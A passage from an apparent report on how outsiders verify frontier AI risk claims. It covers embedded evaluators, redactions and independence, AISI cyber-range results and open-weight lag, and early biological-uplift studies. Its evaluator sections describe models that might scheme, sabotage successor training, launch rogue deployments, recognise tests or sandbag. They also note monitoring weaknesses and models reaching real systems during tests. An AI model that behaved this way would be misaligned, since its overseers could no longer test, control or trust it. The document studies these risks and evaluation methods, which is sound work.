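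Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep their test questions private from the developer. If the questions reach the training data, a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. Keeping the questions private could become harder when testers work on the company's own equipment.

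Standard terms would spare testers and companies from negotiating each agreement from scratch. The AI Evaluator Forum promotes one such standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the evaluation's subject. METR's 2026 pilot, SecureBio and the nonprofit Transluce were among its early adopters. AEF-1 does not specify how much access each kind of claim requires, a gap the access levels are meant to fill.

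*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) approaches outside access from the developer's side. Hurel and colleagues wrote it for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The taskforce consulted 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. The framework lists seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it has served its purpose. It rates how severe each risk is for six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure, and assigns protective measures to the developer, the tester or both. For the longer term, Hurel and colleagues want a common vocabulary with agreed tiers of access, shared security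 practices, and regular revision as threats change.

The framework mainly helps developers give a more specific reason than "security" when they refuse a request. A tester who asks only to see token probabilities should not face the objections that apply to a request for a copy of the weights. The severity ratings are expert judgements, though, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project, which does not cover access by government regulators.

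### From finished models to embedded evaluators

All these proposals could apply to a tester who examines a nearly finished model for a few days and then leaves. Some testers had wanted a different schedule for years. The AI Security Institute argued for testing a model at several points in its life, such as when it overtakes the previous best model during training or when its developer later connects it to new tools. *Evaluation Awareness*, a brief from the policy think tank IAPS, names Apollo Research, METR and CAISI as testers that lack the time and model access they need for rigorous work.

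In 2026 some developers gave outside testers more access. METR reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later did similar work at OpenAI. In September the leaders of several frontier companies committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company for a sustained period with access close to an employee's.

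Apollo Research published its case for embedding testers that month. Its first argument is that some of the worst losses of control might happen while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might interfere with the training of its successor or start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission. Apollo's example is a 2026 incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. This is a good reason to test earlier, but it doesn't by itself require embedding testers, since METR examined the most capable internal models of four companies in its pilot without doing so.

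Apollo's next premise is that a company's controls matter as much as the model. A tester can ask the company what its monitors cover and what staff do when one raises an alarm, but will learn only what the company knows and chooses to share. A tester embedded in the company can look for uses that the monitors miss. This is probably the best argument for embedding in particular.

Apollo Research (2026) also argues that testers need to see inside a model because of evaluation awareness, its ability to recognise a test. The model may be behaving well only because it has recognised the test. This supports white-box access, but a developer could provide that remotely, and working in the developer's office does not make a test harder to recognise. Embedding testers might still help if it gives them records of the model's everyday work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

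The developer's own staff could do all of this, and Apollo Research concedes that they know their training runs better than an outsider could. But it argues that an outsider can examine sensitive material and report only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more credible without exposing its secrets. Outsiders can also pool rare expertise in AI scheming across several companies. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, agrees that outside assessors bring independent methods and specialised knowledge, but says they cannot replace internal safety work.

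Apollo concludes from these premises that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as an employee. The premises show that testers need to start earlier and see more than they used to, but it is less clear that embedding is the only way to achieve this. Apollo also had a stake in the conclusion, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives a better idea of what the extra access is for. Apollo wants developers to be able to make four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control:

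1. Training did not reward it.
2. Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
3. It never happened during internal deployment.
4. The company would notice if a model reasoned about it.

An outsider with only the finished model can partly check the claim about tests. Checking the other three claims requires training records, logs of internal use and knowledge of how the monitors work. Even an embedded evaluator cannot fully confirm that subversion never happened, because the monitors may have missed it.

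### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It hopes to help evaluators understand its systems as well as it does. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

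The team consists of six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, and they can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment staff. METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic says it has no veto. However, Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it defined beforehand, and it decides which passages fall into them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, but the comparison is limited because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

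OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will work inside OpenAI for four months, under rules that limit what it can see. The team will search training, testing and internal deployment for subversion and anything that encourages it. It will also examine whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning.

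Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. Companies that signed the accord promised to work with independent outside evaluators, which is a weaker promise than Altman's.

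### What testers may publish

Outside testers may see a great deal that their agreements with companies don't let them publish. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval. In its February and March 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies approved which of their confidential information METR could use, but they had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

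METR acknowledged the weaknesses of these terms. Companies could leave partway through without public notice. They could also have any non-public information about themselves removed or made anonymous, and METR mentioned this in the report only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some details that supported the report's main claims were removed without any note to readers.

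METR also left out some unflattering claims about companies on its own initiative, because it could not solidly defend them and did not think they mattered much to the assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

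Leaving out a claim that is weak and beside the point is ordinary editing. But readers cannot tell how often METR did this, or whether it would also have left out a similar claim about an organisation it didn't need. A commenter on METR's post thought that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. METR's disclosures make it easier for readers to allow for this pressure, and few testers have disclosed as much.

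The terms at Anthropic improve on the pilot in one respect, because the company cannot block a finding. This protects the evaluators' conclusions much more than their evidence, although *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company would not be able to silence them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

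Anthropic withheld the redacted information from a parliamentary committee as well as from the public. When the chair of the House of Commons business committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, said the missing information was commercially sensitive. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described this as a trade-off the company was still assessing.

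A right to remove evidence does less damage than a right to block a report, since readers at least learn what the tester concluded. But they have to take the tester's judgement on trust. Cotra objects to this, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI helps readers somewhat by allowing Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Readers who know what a tester could not examine are less likely to feel reassured when a report doesn't mention a subject.

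### How independent the testers are

Critics have questioned METR's independence because of a personal tie between a grant-maker and Anthropic. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in late 2023. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, appears to have recommended about $1.5 million for the centre in 2022, when one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives was married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. It's reasonable to want such ties disclosed, but this one is weak evidence of bias in METR's 2026 findings, because the grant went to METR's parent organisation and by August 2026 METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

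METR's need for model access gives a company more influence over it than an old grant does. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has received model access and tokens from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Free tokens are probably the smaller problem, since a well-funded tester could pay for them. But only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, and a developer that grants access voluntarily can decline to renew it.

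In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum addresses some of these pressures by asking that developers not own or govern their evaluators, or have other significant business with them. It wants companies to admit several organisations with different expertise, and to let them report where they disagree with each other or with company staff. It also asks that evaluators be able to speak directly to a company's board, be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and keep their funding even if their findings embarrass the company. The Forum says evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, with exceptions for customers' data. It also says any redaction process should have a time limit and protect only certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

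Anthropic's arrangement with METR meets some of these conditions fairly well. METR's access resembles that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and other evaluators cover other subjects. Accenture is a harder case because, as a large consulting company, it would have to show that it has no other significant business with Anthropic. The redactions are also hard to judge. The Forum allows companies to protect intellectual property, so it might accept many of the redactions in METR's November report. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within its redaction categories, so readers depend on the company to apply them narrowly.

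Some critics go further and argue that METR is in no position to check Anthropic, however honest its staff are. METR's own statements lend this some support. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, METR said it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk relied entirely on evidence from Anthropic. METR read the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. It had to assume that the company was answering in good faith, and its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game them.

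There are two main replies. The first is that the problem was more how little companies were willing to share than METR's ability. If so, deeper access is the remedy, and the embedded team can now look up some of what earlier reviewers had to ask about. The second is that METR has already published findings Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet. It reported new weaknesses in the company's monitoring and found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

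These replies answer the charge of bias better than the worry that a company could fool its evaluators. METR's published disagreements show that it will contradict Anthropic, though outsiders can't count the criticisms it chose not to publish. The disagreements don't show that six people would discover something the company had deliberately hidden. Anthropic runs the systems they search and employs the people they interview. Embedding evaluators makes deception harder, because a false account has to match far more records and conversations, but it cannot yet rule deception out.

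### Access, evidence and action

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that outside evaluators produce useful results now that companies have agreed to let them in. A company that admits evaluators has given the public a reason to expect evidence later, but it has not yet shown that its models are safe. Even with access, evaluators may not be able to settle a question. METR found that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

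According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are examining as well as access to it, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Repeating someone else's test may require the model's weights. A tester who examines only the model can miss the effect of the agent software around it.

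Good evidence still has to change what companies do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. The largest study of the question so far is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard. They collected 449 reports on frontier models published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, and the researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under the developers' own safety policies.

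Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 in some documented way, and only one of those led to binding action.

The 86% probably overstates how often companies ignored a warning, because a measure such as a new safeguard or a change to the model counted as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded. Some companies probably did this, since announcing a fix can draw attention to the flaw, but outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up, modelled on those in industries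 such as food, transport and finance. Their data end in August 2026, two months before METR's team moved into Anthropic, so they don't show whether companies will respond more readily to evaluators who work in the same building.

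## Cyber-offence

Outsiders can arguably verify more about cyber-offence than about any other severe risk. Scoring a hacking attempt takes little judgement, because the model either gets control of the target computer or fails to. Testers can also build a simulated network and stage the attack there, where success harms nobody, whereas tests for biological weapons have to rely on stand-ins.

David Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also says that real attackers' work suits automated tools because it gives a clear signal of success, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Published results mostly support the argument for claims about what models can do in a test, but less so for claims about real networks and hardly at all for claims about harm.

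### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

A narrow task tests one skill in a self-contained set-up, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. AISI has 96 of them at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit people with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest suit experts with at least ten years' experience. Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level tasks. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

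On a cyber range, a model has to plan a long attack, carry it out across many machines and recover from its mistakes. A model that can perform individual steps of an attack can't necessarily complete a whole one, so ranges come closer than tests of single skills to what governments worry about.

On both kinds of test, a program can check whether the model reached its goal, although the tester still has to make sure that the model didn't cheat. It is less certain how hard the task was, measured in hours of expert work. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, which take eight hours or more.

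Failures need interpretation too. AISI's cyber range "Cooling Tower" is meant to test whether models can attack the computers that control industrial equipment. The first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did not complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about the model's skill with industrial systems.

Simulation makes cyber-offence testing fairly safe, but not completely. In the summer of 2026, models from four developers reached real systems during security tests.

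### Results from AISI's ranges

"The Last Ones" has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how reliably a model completes the range. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with any true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were about 7%, three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were about 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare.

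For someone who wants to know whether the ability exists, this uncertainty hardly matters. Even at 7%, an attacker who could try ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. It matters much more to someone comparing two models. The same calculation gives these intervals for AISI's range results:

| Model | Range | Complete solves | True rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
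| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

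The last two rows come from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review its security. The models received a single objective, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and had to work out how to achieve it.

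In "The Last Ones", AISI had planted a weak route for models to find. It planted none in Zero Energy, so the two Astra models succeeded by finding ways through that the range's builders had not intended, which is closer to what a real attacker has to do. AISI said the models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. A tester learns less from a failure on a range without a planted route, because nobody knows that success is possible until some model succeeds.

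According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

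### From a simulated network to a real one

AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about what the models can do in the range, because better agent software, a bigger budget or a human partner might have improved their results. But Zero Energy was easier to attack in several ways than a well-defended company, so the models' success rate against real networks could be lower.

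The biggest difference is that no security team, human or AI, was watching the test network for intruders or responding to them, although automated protection ran on the machines. The test therefore could not show whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or done any damage on a network with active defenders. Some evidence suggests that hiding is a relative weakness. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on two categories of narrow task but 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

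AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This suits a test of capability, but it gives little evidence of what an ordinary user could do with the public version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for high-risk security work and offers a more permissive version to approved security professionals. AISI's result is more relevant to those professionals, and to anyone who gets around the safeguards or steals the model.

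A setup error in the range gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but AISI treats them as having started with a foothold inside the network. The test is therefore good evidence that they can take over a network like this from within, and weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

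Some smaller differences also made the attack easier. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. This could have helped or hindered the models, since it left them fewer ways in but also less to search.

A rough model shows how much all this leaves open. Suppose an attack on a company succeeds only if the attacker gets in (probability a), takes control from the inside (b), and does so before anyone intervenes (c), where each probability assumes that the earlier stages went well. The overall chance of success is then

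a × b × c

Zero Energy is mainly evidence about b for one network, and it suggests that b is high. If b is 100%, the attack succeeds 1% of the time when a and c are both 10%, and 25% of the time when both are 50%. These values for a and c are invented, but AISI's result gives little evidence for one pair over the other.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more careful version of this calculation. It would use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors in which the probability of each depends on the factors that lead to it. The inputs would include test scores and evidence about attackers and defences. The paper reports that many existing cyber thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios and have little connection to empirical evidence. The proposed method would make the assumptions visible,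 but someone would still have to supply the numbers, and outsiders have much better numbers for b than for a or c.

### When models pass the hardest test

AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected the range to hold for a lot longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

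This kind of saturation matters most to testers who want to rule out a capability. While models fail the hardest test, testers can argue that they lack the abilities it requires, though poor elicitation or sandbagging could also explain the failure. Once models pass every time, the results give only a lower bound on their abilities. A model that could only just manage Zero Energy reliably would get the same 12 out of 12 as one that could take over a far better-defended network. AISI can still see that GPT-6.2 Astra is faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, but it can't tell from the range how much more either could do. It also can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than "The Last Ones", so it can't measure how much models have improved since April.

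Public benchmarks have the same problem. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. In its July assessment, CAISI (2026) reported that the strongest models ran code of their choice on the target, the most severe outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the benchmark.

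OpenAI places a model in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its preliminary tests could not rule this out. It has since concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold, and AISI believes its own results support that rating for both Astra models.

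AISI's support depends on what counts as a hardened target. AISI called Zero Energy hardened, but Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both testers could be right, because they used different targets and OpenAI's definition does not specify how well defended a hardened target must be. Even when a program can establish that an attack succeeded, people have to decide whether the target was well defended enough for it to count.

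A tester with a saturated range can add defences to it or build a new one. AISI says it wants to include active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. If the next range also takes five months, developers may release several models before it is ready. Until then, AISI could confirm that a new model is at least as capable as the two Astras, but it would have no range hard enough to rule out that the model is far more capable.

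### Open-weight models

AISI and its partners could build Zero Energy without OpenAI, but AISI needed OpenAI to supply GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. According to Constantin, the tests took place between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. Twelve runs of the median length would take more than a week if done one after another, so AISI must have run several at once.

Testers depend much less on the developer when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. They can test it without permission, train it further, and repeat someone else's test on exactly the same version. Safeguards also complicate the results less, because people who download a model can often remove its trained refusals, and the developer can't monitor or ban them. What a well-equipped tester can get the model to do is therefore close to what a well-equipped attacker could.

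In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model. It did not achieve the most severe outcome in any of the 41 cases. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

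One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, but it still shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own if someone gives it access and tells it to. The 41 failures are less conclusive, because the true success rate could be as high as 7% even if those flaws were a fair sample of similar ones. The testers also called their assessment preliminary, because the way Kimi K3 was hosted let them run only some of their cyber tests. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reports, so anyone with enough computing power can now repeat or extend the work.

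Outsiders can also measure how far open models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with a closed one that scored similarly and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tasks and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on ranges. The lag was therefore 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Kimi K3 roughly fits the pattern, since its average on "The Last Ones" was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier.

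The estimate is based on few models, and AISI gives less weight to the range results because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. When a model stalls in a range, AISI can't tell whether it lacks a particular hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities without the safeguards. If the lag stayed the same, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027. But AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

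Open models also make repeated attempts cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. DeepSeek's model did not get as far in "The Last Ones", but a low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can afford many attempts.

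### Counting flaws and attacks

If models have become much better at finding software flaws, the results should also appear in public records that anyone can count. In early November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

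Counts of reported software flaws are easy to check but hard to interpret. A higher count could mean that models have improved, that more people are using them to look for flaws, or that developers have become quicker to classify a bug as a security flaw. Counts also give a trivial flaw the same weight as one that could shut down a hospital.

Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI separates fixed entries from unfixed ones, which makes it more informative. A fixed entry is good evidence of capability because the software's maintainers thought the flaw was real enough to repair. If the software is open source, outsiders can also inspect the repair. An entry may be unfixed because the maintainers are overwhelmed, consider the flaw minor or don't believe the report, so unfixed entries alone can't show how many serious flaws remain open. Publishing the details of these entries would let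 others check them, but it would also help attackers.

Attacks are closer to the harm that people worry about, but they are harder to count. In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. In early November, experts still had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These statements can all be true, because attackers can use AI more often without the total number of attacks rising by as much.

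The NCSC said that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that attackers were using freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Their success therefore had more to do with trying known methods quickly, thoroughly and at low cost against organisations that had neglected basic security, and is not evidence of the kind of original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy. The NCSC also found these attacks noisy and easy to detect, but it would be less likely to know about any quieter ones.

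Some of the most detailed evidence about misuse comes from the developers. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from 2025 that Anthropic reported. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic for the 80% to 90% figure, because it depends on records of how the attackers used the model. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer has no such records. Outsiders can test the capabilities of open-weight models more easily than those of closed ones, but may find it harder to learn how people misuse them.

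### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Epoch AI, a research group, reports that some sceptics question how dangerous the models are. They argue that GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who expected a catastrophe soon after release. It is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards and attackers may need time to learn to use a new tool.

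Chismon thinks AI will help attackers more, at least for now. An attacker whose attempt fails can try again, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad update or a wrong firewall rule can shut down the business. Defensive work also often has no clear sign of success, so a person has to weigh each action, which slows defenders down.

His argument is stronger for running a network than for repairing software. A developer who fixes a flaw can test the repair before releasing it and often confirm that the original attack no longer works. The record number of patches suggests that AI is already helping with repairs. However, a patch protects only the organisations that install it, and many recent victims had left known weaknesses open. AI might therefore make well-maintained systems safer while making neglected ones more vulnerable.

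*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall. Better statistics on attacks would help, but they would still miss much of what defenders gain, because a flaw repaired before an attacker uses it leaves no incident to count.

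## Biological weapons uplift

A claim about biological weapons uplift is mostly about how much a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and videos, whereas a claim about cyber-offence is mostly about what a model can do to a computer. A model that knows a great deal of biology may still provide little uplift, because its users could have found the same facts elsewhere or could not act on them. It may also help a trained biologist a lot and a beginner hardly at all, so an estimate of uplift means little unless it specifies the user.

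Testers can report how much a model helps people succeed at a task as the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, or as the difference between the two rates. These measures can leave very different impressions. If a model raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, the ratio is 4, but the difference is only 0.3 percentage points. That difference adds 0.03 expected successes if ten people try and 30 if 10,000 do, but testing a model cannot establish how many people will try.

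Nobody can safely test whether AI helps someone make a biological weapon, so the evidence comes from three kinds of substitute test: expert questions, computer tasks for novices, and laboratory work with harmless material. The more closely a test resembles the real task, the slower and more expensive it is.

### Expert questions

SecureBio's 2025 Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems but excludes explicitly hazardous material. The leading model at the time outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026).

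The experts scored only about 22%, partly because the format is strict. For each question, they had to pick every true statement from a list of 4 to 10, and they got no credit if they made a single mistake. Someone who guesses true or false for each of n statements gets them all right with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about 6% for four statements and 0.1% for ten.

Models have improved since then. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has a similar format, models from mid-2025 averaged 41% on their own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, which the company Reflection released in November 2026, scored 61%, compared with a human expert baseline of 31%. Reflection also ran the older virology test, but used only the 107 of its 279 questions that need no images, so the result isn't comparable with scores on the full test.

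Question sets are cheap, and testers can run the same one on every new model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A low score used to be mildly reassuring, but models now outscore experts, so these tests mainly confirm that models have the relevant knowledge. They don't show whether a person could use it.

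Some newer tests require a model to do practical work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents use biology software to complete molecular biology tasks, and the researchers checked one task in a laboratory. The agents matched or exceeded a sample of human experts. AISI found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

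### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, measured what people could do with help from AI models. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use several leading models from 2025.

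After statistical adjustment, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5.

On the virology test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, while experts scored 22%. On the pathogen test, novices scored 10% with the internet alone and 41% with models, while experts scored 31%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison favors the novices if they took longer. On a third test, of molecular biology, experts scored 33% and novices with models scored 25%.

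Models made no clear difference on one long set of virology tasks, where novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, since models could otherwise have helped novices find it. Part of the instructions was also missing, and models sometimes refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.

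The best models working alone often outscored novices using models. On the molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49%. A more skilled user might therefore have scored higher with the same models.

The study is good evidence that people without a biology background can get expert-level answers from a model. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because the written and multiple-choice results came from only ten people, and some participants had experience testing or prompting models. It also tested only tasks done on a computer, so it can't show whether anyone could carry out the physical work.

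### Novices in a laboratory

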